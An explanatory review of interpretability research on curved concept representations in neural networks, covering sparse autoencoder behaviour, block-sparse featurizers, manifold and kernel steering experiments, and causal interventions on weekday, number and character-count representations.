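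Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs behave this way. They suggest $\alpha$ might be 0.5 to 0.7, based on how often features fire in Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Gemma 2. But their formula makes the slope $-(1+\alpha)$, and they measured slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, which would make $\alpha$ negative. They also checked whether features crowd together. If a hundred features were spaced evenly around a circle, each would have a neighbour with a cosine similarity of 0.998, and such close pairs were rare in Gemma Scope. In the SAE they examined in detail, one member of each close pair never fired.

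Their most important result is that the SAEs stopped tiling when they let the points vary in strength (distance from the centre) as well as position, so that the points filled a thick shell. The loss levelled off after about two features per dimension, probably one for each direction along each axis. This amounts to capture, except that each axis needs two features because a feature's strength can't be negative. Engels and colleagues found that weekday activations in real models also vary in strength, so one might have expected Llama's SAEs to capture them.

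Two differences might explain the dilution in Llama. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on one shape at a time, with no other concepts in the data. They also say they are unsure what an SAE would do with a curve that ripples through many dimensions, as the weekday loop seems to. Nobody has yet varied these conditions in one experiment, so the cause of the dilution isn't settled.

### Steering with one piece of a curve

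If a feature covers only part of a curve, adding its decoder direction is a poor way to move along the curve. In the shattered circle, adding the Tuesday feature with strength 1 to the Monday point gives $(1.62, 0.78)$, which points halfway between Monday and Tuesday but lies 1.80 from the centre instead of 1. At strength 3, the direction is still 12 degrees short of Tuesday and the distance has grown to 3.7. Adding more strength moves the activation further off the circle, and it never reaches Tuesday's direction because the Monday component remains.

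Removing Monday's feature and adding Tuesday's would move the representation exactly to Tuesday. On the diluted circle, moving 54 degrees means switching off three features and switching on three others, each by the right amount. This requires knowing which features belong to the circle and in what order they lie.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this geometry explains the poor results of SAE features in tests such as AxBench. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by comparing steering with single features to steering with groups. Their steering check didn't use an SAE. They sorted prompts into five to ten bins by a known label, such as the temperature in degrees, averaged the activations in each bin after a PCA, and interpolated linearly between consecutive centroids. Adding the resulting shifts to a base prompt's activations smoothly changed the probabilities of words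 such as "cold", "warm" and "hot". This is evidence that positions along the labelled curve affect the model, but it doesn't show whether a group of SAE features could supply the same path.

### Putting the pieces back together

One way to find such groups without labels is to cluster features with similar decoder directions. Engels and colleagues did this and isolated the years that Modell and colleagues later measured. But features that belong to the same manifold can have dissimilar directions. The two features that capture a circle are perpendicular, so they look unrelated. On a shattered circle, neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62, while Monday and Thursday have −0.90.

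Bhalla and colleagues look at which features are active together instead. They reduce each feature to $s_i = +1$ when it is active and $-1$ when it isn't, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures how features $i$ and $j$ depend on each other after accounting for all the others, so two features that merely occur in the same kinds of text need not be strongly coupled.

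The signs of the couplings differ between the three regimes. Couplings are positive between features that capture a manifold, because they are active together, and negative between features that shatter one, because they exclude each other. Since both patterns indicate membership of the same manifold, the method looks for communities of strongly coupled features regardless of sign. It then keeps the communities whose activity varies mainly along a few directions. Dilution mixes positive and negative couplings, and Bhalla and colleagues say that its communities are not well defined. They also place real SAEs in this regime, where the method is therefore at its weakest.

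They compared five measures of similarity on nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising model's couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given that another is, separated the three concepts most cleanly. Decoder similarity and the correlation of strengths failed to separate them. With so few features, the comparison is more an illustration than a benchmark, and it gives little reason to prefer the Ising model to the simpler measure.

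The full procedure, applied to one BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 features, recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, three of the nine concepts that the team had mapped with labels. It also found a group that the team had not been looking for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise measurements in scientific text are. Bhalla and colleagues call such analysis "a workaround, not a solution", because the groups can be no better than the features they come from. Goodfire, where much of the team is based, doubted in a post about the work that processing SAE features afterwards was the most efficient route, and announced new architectures.

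### Featurizers that work in blocks

*Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues for different SAE designs rather than a universal one. According to the paper, SAEs fail to recover concepts when their design ignores that some concepts have more dimensions than others and that a flat boundary can't separate some concepts from the rest.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, design a featurizer for the additive mixture of manifolds. Where an SAE has single directions, their block-sparse featurizer has blocks of $b$ directions, each of which spans a small subspace. The encoder computes $b$ numbers for every block, and a selection rule keeps whole blocks or drops them:

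$$u = Eh + c, \qquad z_g = \begin{cases} u_g & \text{if } \|u_g\| \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad \hat h = \sum_g D_g z_g.$$

Here $u_g$ is the part of $u$ in block $g$, and $D_g$ holds the block's decoder directions. There is no ReLU, so the values in a block can be negative, which lets the block represent any point in its subspace.

Suppose one block has the numbers $(0.6, -0.8)$ and another has $(0.7, 0.65)$. Their lengths are 1 and 0.96, so if $k = 1$, the first block is kept with both its numbers. An SAE that kept the two largest of the four numbers would keep 0.7 and 0.65 and lose the stronger concept.

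This is the basic version. The Grassmannian version makes the directions within each block perpendicular and uses the transposed and rescaled decoder as its encoder. The group-lasso version has no fixed $k$. It shortens every block by a fixed threshold and removes those that reach zero. With a threshold of 0.2, the first block above becomes $(0.48, -0.64)$.

A block's length gives the concept's strength $\rho_f$, and its direction gives the value $u_f$, the position on the manifold. The individual numbers in a block have no fixed meaning, because rotating them together with the block's directions leaves the block's contribution unchanged. Fel and colleagues therefore run a PCA on each block's contributions and read positions from the result.

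On synthetic sums of known shapes, single blocks reconstructed single shapes with an $R^2$ of 0.93 to 0.97, compared with 0.99 for an ideal decoder and 0.53 for a TopK SAE. The data followed exactly the model that the featurizer assumes, so this test checks that the featurizer works as designed but doesn't show that real activations have that form.

#### Vision models

DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels, is a better test. Fel and colleagues count the bits needed to describe an activation to a given accuracy, including those for the list of active parts, their strengths, the remaining error and the dictionary itself. Blocks save the most bits on the list. Naming 10 active blocks out of 1,000 takes 78 bits, while naming 40 active features out of 4,000 takes 319. At the accuracy that DINOv3's classification and segmentation need, blocks of two to four dimensions gave shorter descriptions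 than larger blocks or single directions. Blocks with 16 dimensions available used only about three on average.

One block tracked how much sunlight fell on an object, across twelve computer-rendered models and a range of sun positions. Another tracked the amount of cast shadow.

The closest parallel to the weekdays comes from InceptionV1, an older image classifier with well-known neurons for curves at different angles. Single neurons and SAE features each respond to a narrow range of angles, so they tile the full circle. A different featurizer recovered the whole closed curve in one block of 16 dimensions, which responded to all 360 degrees. As the angle made one full turn, the block's contribution circled once in one plane, twice in a second and three times in a third, and these three motions made up 89 per cent of its variance. The constructed weekday loop has the same form, except that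 its three circles are equal in size.

Fel and colleagues also steered inside discovered blocks in the image generator Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). They picked a block that represents pretzels, asked the model for a pretzel, and held the block at a chosen value through four steps of image generation. Different values produced pretzels with different twists and braids. To explore a block more systematically, they fitted a Kohonen map, a grid that bends to follow the data, to the block's activations and generated one image per grid point. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun report that, for hats, brim angle and crown shape varied smoothly across the grid.

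This does connect discovery to steering, since no one labelled the positions in the block. However, researchers still chose the block, and the prompt already specified the concept, so the block only varied the concept's details. The evidence is pictures, with no comparison against a straight path or an SAE feature. Fel and colleagues treat it as evident from their assumptions that the edits stay on the manifold. But a 16-dimensional block leaves plenty of empty space around a curved cloud of activations, so the edits stay near the data because of the fitted grid, not the block alone.

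#### Language models

*Structuring Sparsity* contains no language-model experiments, and Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity would suit language poorly if applied directly. They expect other structures, such as hierarchies or changes over time, to need their own featurizers. So far, the designs with multidimensional parts for language models are the bilinear autoencoders of Dooms and Gauderis and a few others.

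Francel introduced SMixAE in 2026 to discover manifolds in language models without supervision. On the synthetic sums of Fel and colleagues, its $R^2$ per shape was 0.71. Allowing negative strengths and selecting whole blocks raised this to 0.85.

Results on real language models are easier to assess for the mixture of factor analysers (MFA), which Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, trained on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. MFA divides activation space into up to 32,000 regions. Each region $r$ has a centre $\mu_r$ and ten directions of local variation, the columns of $W_r$, so that an activation in it is

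$$h = \mu_r + W_r v + \text{noise}.$$

Some regions cover a broad theme such as film genres, with local directions that separate fantasy from detective stories. Others centre on a single word, such as "National".

MFA assigns an activation to one region, or divides the assignment among several, but it doesn't add regions together. If Tuesday and French both contribute to an activation, MFA needs a separate region for the combination. On the synthetic sums, where several shapes are always present, its $R^2$ was 0.38, and Fel and colleagues raised it to 0.88 by adding the regions' contributions. Bhalla and colleagues trained an MFA at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, which explained about 55 per cent of the variance, much less than their SAEs did.

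It nevertheless steers fairly well. Shafran and colleagues move an activation part of the way to a region's centre, $(1-\alpha)h + \alpha\mu_r$, and let the model continue the words "I think that". The median score for concept and fluency was roughly double that of SAE features on Gemma, and about a third higher on Llama except at one early layer. Prompting and the trained vectors of ReFT-r1 still did better. The comparison with SAEs isn't quite even, because each unsupervised method produced its own concepts and a broad theme may be easier to steer toward than a narrow one.

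This kind of steering also follows a straight line, towards a centre that MFA found. Curved concepts usually spread over several regions. Of 670 regions, 61 per cent shared their theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours. Following such a concept would require finding the chain of neighbouring regions and moving from centre to centre, which Shafran and colleagues did not try.

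## Whether following the curve gives better control

Researchers can test steering along a curve without an autoencoder by fitting the curve to activations with known answers. If even this curve controlled a model no better than a straight line, there would be little reason to steer along manifolds found by autoencoders, which are harder to get right. In May 2026, Wurgaft and colleagues reported that the curve did better than a straight line on all four of their question-answering tasks. The outputs stayed closer to the model's ordinary ones and passed through the values between the endpoints in order. Whether this is better control depends on how they scored the outputs and what they compared the curve with.

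### Four tasks with ordered answers

Wurgaft and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on four kinds of question. Two involved loops (which weekday or month comes a given number of steps after another), and two involved sequences (which letter comes one or two places after another, and how old Bob is if he is some years older than Alice). For up to 50 pairs of values per task, they moved the activation from one value's centroid to the other's in 50 steps, either along the spline or in a straight line. They did this in 16 randomly chosen prompts and recorded the output probabilities at every step.

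They judged these outputs against the behaviour manifold $\mathcal{M}_y$, the spline through the model's average output distributions, which they fitted to the square roots of the probabilities. The naturalness energy of a steering path measures how far its outputs stray from this curve:

$$E = \int_0^1 \min_{q \in \mathcal{M}_y}\Big(-\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i(t)\,q_i}\Big)\,dt.$$

Here $p(t)$ is the output distribution at position $t$ on the path. The distance in brackets is zero if the output matches a distribution on the behaviour manifold. An output split evenly between Monday and Thursday is 0.35 away from one that gives Monday all the probability. In practice, the energy is the sum of the distances at the 50 steps, so dividing it by 50 gives the average distance per step.

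| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 49 | 84 | 48 | 909 |
| Energy along the curve | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Energy along the straight line | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |

The curve had the lower energy in every task, by a factor of 2.8 on average. In plots, the probability moved in order along the curve, from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, but jumped between distant values along the straight line. Near the midpoint of the line, unrelated tokens sometimes had more probability than any single value of the concept.

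The outputs along the curve are "natural" only in a relative sense. On ages, they were on average 0.10 from the behaviour manifold at each step, about five times as far as the outputs of straight-line steering on weekdays. One possible reason is that manifold steering changes only 64 principal components. With 909 different age questions, the rest of the activation may still contain information about the original answer.

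### What the naturalness energy rewards

A low energy doesn't guarantee good control. An activation that stayed at Monday for all 50 steps would score close to zero, because Monday's ordinary output lies on the behaviour manifold. So would a path whose output jumped cleanly from Monday to Thursday, skipping the two days between. The energy penalises outputs that resemble no ordinary answer, such as an even split between Monday and Thursday. It does not measure whether the values come in the right order, so the study's evidence for order comes from the plots.

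The direct line is also a weak baseline, because the spline uses the centroid of every value between the endpoints. This matters most for ages. One plotted path runs from 36 to 91, with 54 centroids in between and only 50 steps, so it is close to a list of average activations in order, and the shape of the curve between centroids has little effect. Weekday paths test the curve better because most of their steps fall between centroids.

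The comparison is also uneven because straight-line steering overwrites the whole activation, while manifold steering overwrites only the 64 components. Oozeer and colleagues reran the four tasks with both a straight line and a spline confined to 64 components, and the spline's advantage in energy almost disappeared. On letters, the spline scored 0.023 and the line 0.026. The two tied on weekdays, and the line did slightly better on months and ages.

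This is weaker evidence against the curve than it seems, because in some tasks neither path moved the model much. In the weekday task, the most likely next token was the name of a day at only 4 to 5 per cent of the steps. Oozeer and colleagues point out that a path that barely changes the output automatically stays close to ordinary behaviour. The letter task is the fairest test, since about 80 per cent of its steps produced a letter. On that task, the spline's energy was 11 per cent lower than the line's, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues had found it 65 per cent lower.

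The wording of the prompts may explain some of the difference. In the original study, all 49 weekday questions share one template, so 64 components can hold everything that distinguishes them. The rerun used 21 wordings of each question, so many of the 64 components may describe the wording, leaving part of the answer in dimensions that neither path changes. The spline's advantage in ordering held up better in the rerun, where it passed through more of the intermediate values than any other method on months, letters and ages.

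### From outputs back to activations

Beyond claiming that curves steer better, Wurgaft and colleagues argue that the curve of activations and the curve of outputs have the same shape, because both reflect how the model organises the concept. They test this by comparing distances and then searching for activations that produce a chosen sequence of outputs.

| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
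|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with output distances, along the curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Correlation with output distances, straight line | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Match between searched path and curve ($R^2$) | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Match between straight line and curve ($R^2$) | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The first two rows give the correlation between distances in activation space, measured either along the curve or in a straight line, and distances along the behaviour manifold. The correlations for distances along the curve are very high, but much of this is because both curves pass through the same 91 ages in order. Any two such curves will put 20 close to 21 and far from 70. If the steps along each curve varied in length by about 20 per cent, independently of the other curve, the correlation would still be above 0.99.

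The low correlations for straight lines are also hard to interpret, because they compare straight distances between activations with curved distances between outputs. Comparing straight distances in both spaces would be fairer.

The search is better evidence, because it started from a straight line and used no information about where the activation curve was. For weekdays, the outputs have seven independent probabilities and the search could adjust 32 components, so there were many ways to produce the same output at each point. The path still moved from the straight line towards the curve.

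The $R^2$ values probably overstate the match somewhat. Wurgaft and colleagues project the two paths onto the directions that account for 99 per cent of the curve's variation before comparing them, so differences in other directions don't lower the score. Even with this projection, $R^2$ is only 0.47 for ages. The target outputs also pass through the intermediate values in order, which would pull any successful path towards the centroids of those values. The result therefore supports passing through Tuesday and Wednesday on the way to Thursday more strongly than it supports a particular bend between them.

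A similar experiment outside language used Mountain Car, a task in which a simulated car has to build up momentum to escape a valley. The team trained a small recurrent network to predict the next video frame and fitted a curve to its activations as a function of the car's position. Distances along this curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the behaviour manifold, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. But the network doesn't output a position, so the researchers calculated one from how close each activation was to points on the activation curve. The activation curve and the behaviour manifold therefore both came from the same activations.

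The network's predicted frames don't have this problem. In them, the car moved smoothly up the hill when steering followed the curve, but blurred and then jumped to its destination when steering followed the straight line.

### Changing one thing and leaving the rest alone

Someone who steers a model usually wants to change one property and keep the others. Weekday paths provide little evidence about whether steering does this, since only the day varies. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore borrowed a task with two coordinates from Core Francisco Park and colleagues. It assigns unrelated nouns, such as "film" and "rain", to the positions on a five-by-five grid. The prompt is a random walk of 2,048 words, in which each word is a neighbour of the previous one. Given enough of the walk, Llama 3.1 8B predicts words next to the current position, and the centroids of its activations form a bent version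 of the grid.

The team fitted a surface through the 25 centroids, using the known grid coordinates. Moving along one coordinate of the surface shifted the prediction from row to row while mostly keeping it in the same column, and moving along the other did the reverse. On straight paths, the prediction again jumped between the endpoints. The results were similar for a nine-by-nine grid rolled into a cylinder. These words have no such arrangement outside the prompt, so a model can form a usable surface for an arrangement given only in the prompt.

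In Llama 3.1 70B, the second property was the model's certainty. The researchers grouped weekday questions by how many days they added, from 1–5 up to 16–20. Larger numbers made the model less certain, and the groups formed a stack of rings. Steering around any of the first three rings went through the days in order, and the model was less certain on each successive ring. A user could in principle change the day without changing the model's certainty, or the other way round.

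*The Shape of Beliefs* tests whether steering can change the mean of a model's predicted distribution without also changing its spread. The prompts are long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about a hundred numbers, Llama 3.2 1B's probabilities for the next one roughly match that distribution, including its mean and spread. The experiment uses activations from prompts whose distributions have means between 300 and 700, all with a standard deviation of 100.

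Moving the activations for a mean of 300 halfway towards those for 700 in a straight line brought the mean to about 500, but made the distribution much wider. Moving them along a spline through the centroids mostly preserved the width. A linear classifier trained to tell a mean of 300 from one of 350 became less accurate on pairs of means further along the curve, which is further evidence that no single direction represents the mean. An independent reproduction gave the same contrast between the straight line and the spline.

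This comparison also favors the spline, because the researchers had activations for a mean of 500 and the spline could pass through their average. A stricter test would fit the spline without those activations.

It is also unclear whether the straight line had to fail. The researchers steered at the last layer, where the $\sqrt{p_0 p_1}$ rule for the midpoint of a straight line holds if the output scores are linear in the activation. For exact normal distributions with means 300 and 700 and the same standard deviation, the rule gives a normal distribution with mean 500 and an unchanged standard deviation, so the straight line would work perfectly.

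The extra width must come from departures from this ideal. It could come from the normalisation step just before the output, or from the model giving unlikely numbers too much probability. With exact normal distributions, 300 would be 0.14 times as likely as 500 at the halfway point. If the model never gave a distant number less than a hundredth of the peak probability, 300 would be 0.74 times as likely as 500. The straight line might then fail more because of how the model treats improbable numbers than because of how it represents the mean.

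Whether a wide distribution is "off-manifold" also depends on which inputs count as ordinary. *The Shape of Beliefs* includes prompts in which the mean of the numbers suddenly switches from 300 to 700. The model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its distribution widened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. Widening is sensible when the evidence has just changed, and it shows that the model reaches wide distributions without steering. Someone who wants to change only the mean won't want the extra width, but the model's own response to new evidence doesn't follow the constant-width curve either.

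Controlling the mean and standard deviation together is harder. The reproduction also tested whether adding together one curve for each could reach any combination of the two. This worked near the point where the curves met but got worse towards extreme combinations. The grid experiment avoided the problem by fitting a single surface to every combination, which requires many more labelled centroids.

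### Steering with fewer labels

Oozeer and colleagues do without the labels and the order by following the shortest path under their encoder's learned measure of output distance. They need centroids only as endpoints for the evaluation. Their results for Llama 3.1 8B, including the spline and straight line confined to 64 components, were:

| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
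| Energy, straight line | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.026 | 0.188 |
| Energy, spline | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.023 | 0.208 |
| Energy, learned path | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.531 |
| Target most likely at the end, line or spline | 29% | 100% | 42% | 100% |
| Target most likely at the end, learned path | 76% | 100% | 48% | 100% |
| Intermediate values visited, spline | 37% | 82% | 59% | 95% |
| Intermediate values visited, learned path | 63% | 50% | 28% | 14% |

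The learned path was far more natural than the others on weekdays and months, which have few values, but less natural on letters and ages. Oozeer and colleagues suggest that the encoder's geometry diverges from the model's as the number of possible answers grows. They also say they may not have trained the encoder enough, since they report one training run per task. On ages, the learned path visited only 14 per cent of the values in between and skipped the rest, much as straight paths did for Wurgaft and colleagues.

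The learned path ends better because its last step writes in the full target centroid, not because of its route. A straight line through all 4,096 dimensions would end at the same point, but the study didn't include one. The other two methods finish with only 64 components of the centroid, so they have the same lower success rate.

Some of the difference in energy could also come from replacing the whole activation, which no straight line or spline in the study did. Oozeer and colleagues trained other encoders that worked within 64 components, varying what the encoder learned from and how strongly. None of the 22 versions they had run steered the model, and their energies were almost the same as the straight line's. The gains appeared only when the method replaced the whole activation.

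They also checked the encoder against the measure it approximates, by differentiating through the remaining layers of the model. For weekdays, this took about three minutes per path instead of 30 seconds. The two methods gave nearly identical paths, whose points differed on average by 0.2 per cent of the distance between the endpoints. The encoder may be an excellent substitute, or both searches may have stayed close to the straight line from which they started. Running a straight line and a spline in all 4,096 dimensions would help to distinguish these explanations, and the team lists this control among the most direct follow-ups.

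One of the failed encoders is especially relevant to discovered manifolds because it learned its distances using only the arrangement of the activations and not the model's outputs. This makes it the closest of these methods to what Dooms and Gauderis proposed. Its failure is only weak evidence against their proposal, because encoders that used output distances also failed within 64 components. But it shows that a method can learn a curved geometry from activations and still have almost no effect on the model's outputs.

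### Behaviours that no single token names

All the tasks so far end in a day, a letter or a number, so the next token shows the concept's value. *Curveball Steering* (the March 2026 paper on steering with kernel PCA) covers broader behaviours. Four come from multiple-choice questions: self-awareness, wealth-seeking, power-seeking and corrigibility, which is the willingness to accept correction or shutdown. The other four are traits of free text: humour, rudeness, excitement and sadness.

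Kernel PCA expands each activation into its entries and the products of those entries, then runs PCA on the expanded vectors. It never has to write out the products, because the dot product of two expanded vectors has a short formula,

$$k(x, y) = (x \cdot y + 1)^p,$$

with $p = 2$ or $3$ here. The method keeps about 20 components. Let $\phi$ map an activation to these components and let $\psi$ map approximately back. The steered activation is

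$$h' = \psi\big(\phi(h) + \alpha d\big) + \big(h - \psi(\phi(h))\big),$$

where $d$ points from the average example without the behaviour to the average example with it. The last bracket puts back whatever the mapping loses. A straight step of length $\alpha$ among the components becomes a curved one among the activations. When $p = 2$, these products are the ones that a bilinear autoencoder reconstructs, and the same obstacle arises: most points in the expanded space correspond to no activation. The researchers estimate $\psi$ from the training activations instead.

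The researchers offer two arguments that curvature is the reason to steer this way. One uses variational autoencoders, which compress each activation into a short code and then rebuild it with a decoder. For pairs of codes, the researchers divided the length of the shortest path by the straight-line distance. Many of the ratios were well above 1, which they take as evidence against a flat geometry. But they measured the path by how much the rebuilt activation changes and the straight line by how much the code changes, so the two lengths are in different units. If the decoder multiplied every code by three, all the ratios would be 3 even though the geometry would be flat.

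The other argument comes from synthetic data. The researchers placed two groups of points on a sphere, embedded it in 512 dimensions, and varied its curvature $\kappa$ from 0.1 to 20. They tried to move points from one group towards the other. Kernel steering roughly matched or beat linear steering in 72.9 per cent of the conditions. At high curvature, the points it moved ended up about a third as far from the surface as those moved by linear steering.

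However, the sphere's radius was $10/\kappa$, so raising the curvature from 0.1 to 20 shrank the radius from 100 to 0.5. A straight step of the same length overshoots a smaller sphere by more. Kernel steering can't overshoot in the same way, because in this experiment $\psi$ returns a weighted average of training points. Apart from the small correction in the last bracket, the result stays among those points however large $\alpha$ is. The experiment shows the benefit of staying among the training points, but doesn't separate it from any benefit of following the curve.

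The results on language models are mixed. The first four rows of the table give the largest increase in the probability of the answer that matches the behaviour, in percentage points. The last four give the increase in a language model's rating of the trait, out of 100.

| Behaviour | Llama 3.2 1B, kernel | Llama 3.2 1B, linear | Phi-3.5-mini, kernel | Phi-3.5-mini, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
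| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

The method in *Curveball Steering* beat linear steering in 10 of 16 comparisons, lost in five and tied in one, although the abstract describes it as consistently better. It did best on multiple-choice questions, winning seven of eight comparisons. On free text in Llama, it lost three of four, with a wide margin on rudeness.

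The most striking result, a rise of 93.4 points in corrigibility, comes from a model in which linear steering hardly affected any multiple-choice answer. On free text, however, linear steering raised the same model's ratings by 61 to 90 points. A poor choice of layer or strength for the multiple-choice questions could therefore explain some of the gap. The ratings measure only how strongly a trait appears, while AxBench also scores fluency and instruction-following.

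Each of these behaviours has only two labelled classes, present and absent, so a path has no intermediate values to pass through. Any benefit from kernel steering must therefore come from adjusting the step to the starting activation. The researchers found some evidence for this when they split the activations for one behaviour into clusters. The best straight step differed from cluster to cluster and from the single overall vector. This suggests testing a simpler alternative, a separate straight vector for each cluster.

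They also measured the rank correlation between the size of kernel steering's steps and how far activations were from their targets. On Llama, the correlation was between 0.38 and 0.54 for self-awareness, wealth-seeking and power-seeking, where kernel steering did better, and −0.42 for corrigibility, where it did worse. The researchers propose the correlation as a quick check on which method to use. This remains a hypothesis, because they tested only eight behaviours and the correlations were near zero for the four free-text traits.

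The kernel method also takes more computation, because it compares the current activation with thousands of training activations for every generated token. The researchers tested it only on models with fewer than four billion parameters.

### The untested proposal

Dooms and Gauderis proposed steering a language model along a manifold that an autoencoder found without being given the concept, but none of these experiments does this. In every case, the researchers chose the concept first and supplied labelled examples, known parameters or a list of relevant tokens. Wurgaft and colleagues say that an unsupervised way to fit and navigate the manifold would make their method much more widely applicable.

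None of them tests refusal or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) either. Wurgaft and colleagues list both as future work, along with persuasion. Their method needs a behaviour manifold to measure naturalness. They could build one because each answer in their tasks is a single token that names the concept's value. A refusal can take many forms and run to several sentences, so it has no predefined set of values to average over. Ordinary text may also not isolate such a concept as well as their question templates did.

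They nevertheless suggest that the familiar problems of linear steering, such as incoherent text and side effects, come from assuming a flat geometry where the real one is curved. Their experiments can't establish this, because the language model never writes more than one token. The experiments also change only the model's answer. As they acknowledge, the most interesting control would change a quantity that the model computes before reaching its answer, such as the shape of an object whose weight it has to predict.

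## What would verify that a discovered manifold drives behaviour

One way to test whether a model uses a manifold is to change a quantity the model still has to work with and see whether its answer changes to match. For instance, if researchers replace Monday's activation with Friday's and the model answers a weekday arithmetic question as though it were about Friday, later layers used the edited day. Three studies have tested curved features this way, one on weekdays and months, one on whole numbers, and one on the number of characters in a line of text. Only the study of weekdays and months intervened on a shape that an SAE had found.

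### Weekdays, numbers and character counts

Engels and colleagues asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B weekday questions with all 49 combinations of seven starting days and seven durations. Mistral answered 31 correctly and Llama 29. In their first experiment, they reduced the activations at the starting day's token to five principal components and used labels to train a linear probe that placed each day at its own point on a circle. To change the day, they set the position on this circle to another day's and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this worked almost as well as copying the whole activation from a prompt with that starting day. The position on the circle therefore contains nearly all the information that later layers use from that token.

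They also tried copying the five principal components, which usually worked less well. But in that case they left the rest of the activation unchanged, so it could still have held traces of the old day. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the circle is a better target than the flat space around it.

In a second experiment, they clustered the features of an SAE at layer 8 of Mistral by the similarity of their decoder directions, found that one cluster contained the weekdays, and intervened in that cluster's plane. They needed labels only to locate each day within the plane. After the edit, the logit of the new answer (its score before the softmax) exceeded that of the old answer by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for a circle fitted directly to the labelled prompts. This made the new answer typically about 7 times as likely as the old one, compared with 13 times for the circle.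 But the SAE's plane transferred better between layers. At layer 6, it gave a lead of 2.32, while the circle fitted at layer 8 had almost no effect.

This is the closest precedent for what Dooms and Gauderis proposed, because the SAE found the plane without any information about weekdays, and editing a position in the plane changed the answer. However, the edits only switched between the seven known days. The intervention was necessary because a model can have a weekday circle without being able to answer the questions. GPT-2's SAE features gave an equally neat circle, but the model answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, about as many as guessing would.

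Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models add whole numbers below 100. They used no SAE. A Fourier analysis of GPT-J's activations suggested that numbers repeat with periods of 2, 5 and 10, as one would expect from evenness and last digits, and the researchers added a period of 100. They then modelled the activation for a number $a$ as

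$$h(a) = C\,\big[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\,\big]^\top,$$

and found the matrix $C$ by linear regression. They call this shape a helix, because it goes round several circles while it advances along a line.

They tested this by running the model on a problem such as $a' + b$, replacing the activation at $a'$ with the fitted activation for $a$, and measuring how much the logit of the correct answer to $a + b$ rose. The table covers addition and five other tasks. It gives the rise at each method's best layer as a percentage of the rise from copying the real activation, so a figure above 100 means the fitted activation had a larger effect than the real one.

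| Task | Helix | Circles only | Polynomial | Nine principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 86% | 82% | 37% | 74% |
| $a - 23$ | 95% | 88% | 39% | 83% |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 83% | 96% |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 66% | 62% | 62% | 85% |
| Remainder of $a$ divided by 2 | 113% | 114% | 90% | 102% |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 68% | 65% | 44% | 71% |

On addition, the helix recovered 86 per cent of the effect of the real activation. A nine-term polynomial, which also traces a curve, recovered only 37 per cent, so the kind of curve matters. Nine principal components did better than the helix on three tasks, though, which means the helix leaves out something those tasks need.

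The study also included controls that few other studies have. Leaving some of the numbers out of the fit made no meaningful difference. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect. Ablating the helix's dimensions harmed addition about as much as ablating the entire activation.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires a count of the characters already on the current line. The first clue came from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, with 10 million features. On one prompt, two of its features were active at the end of the line, one for counts of about 35 to 55 characters and the other for about 45 to 65. The researchers averaged every feature's activation at each known character count and found a family of ten such features.

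The features led the team to the curve, but the interventions used a subspace built from labels. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six principal components captured 95 per cent of the variance among the averages. They then took a line of 42 characters and made the model treat it as a line of $c$ characters:

$$h' = h - \mu_{42} + \mu_c,$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average activation for count $c$. Making this change within the six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. Ablating the subspace hurt the model's predictions substantially only where the next token was a line break, whereas they used a random subspace of the same size as the baseline.

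Certain attention heads in later layers rotate the curve for the current count until it lines up, at a small offset, with the curve for the line's total width. The rotation raises the cosine similarity between matching points on the two curves from about 0.25 to nearly 1. A head can then compare directions to detect when the line is close to its end. Tracing these steps gives stronger evidence that the model uses the shape than an edit alone could, because it identifies the operation that depends on the curve.

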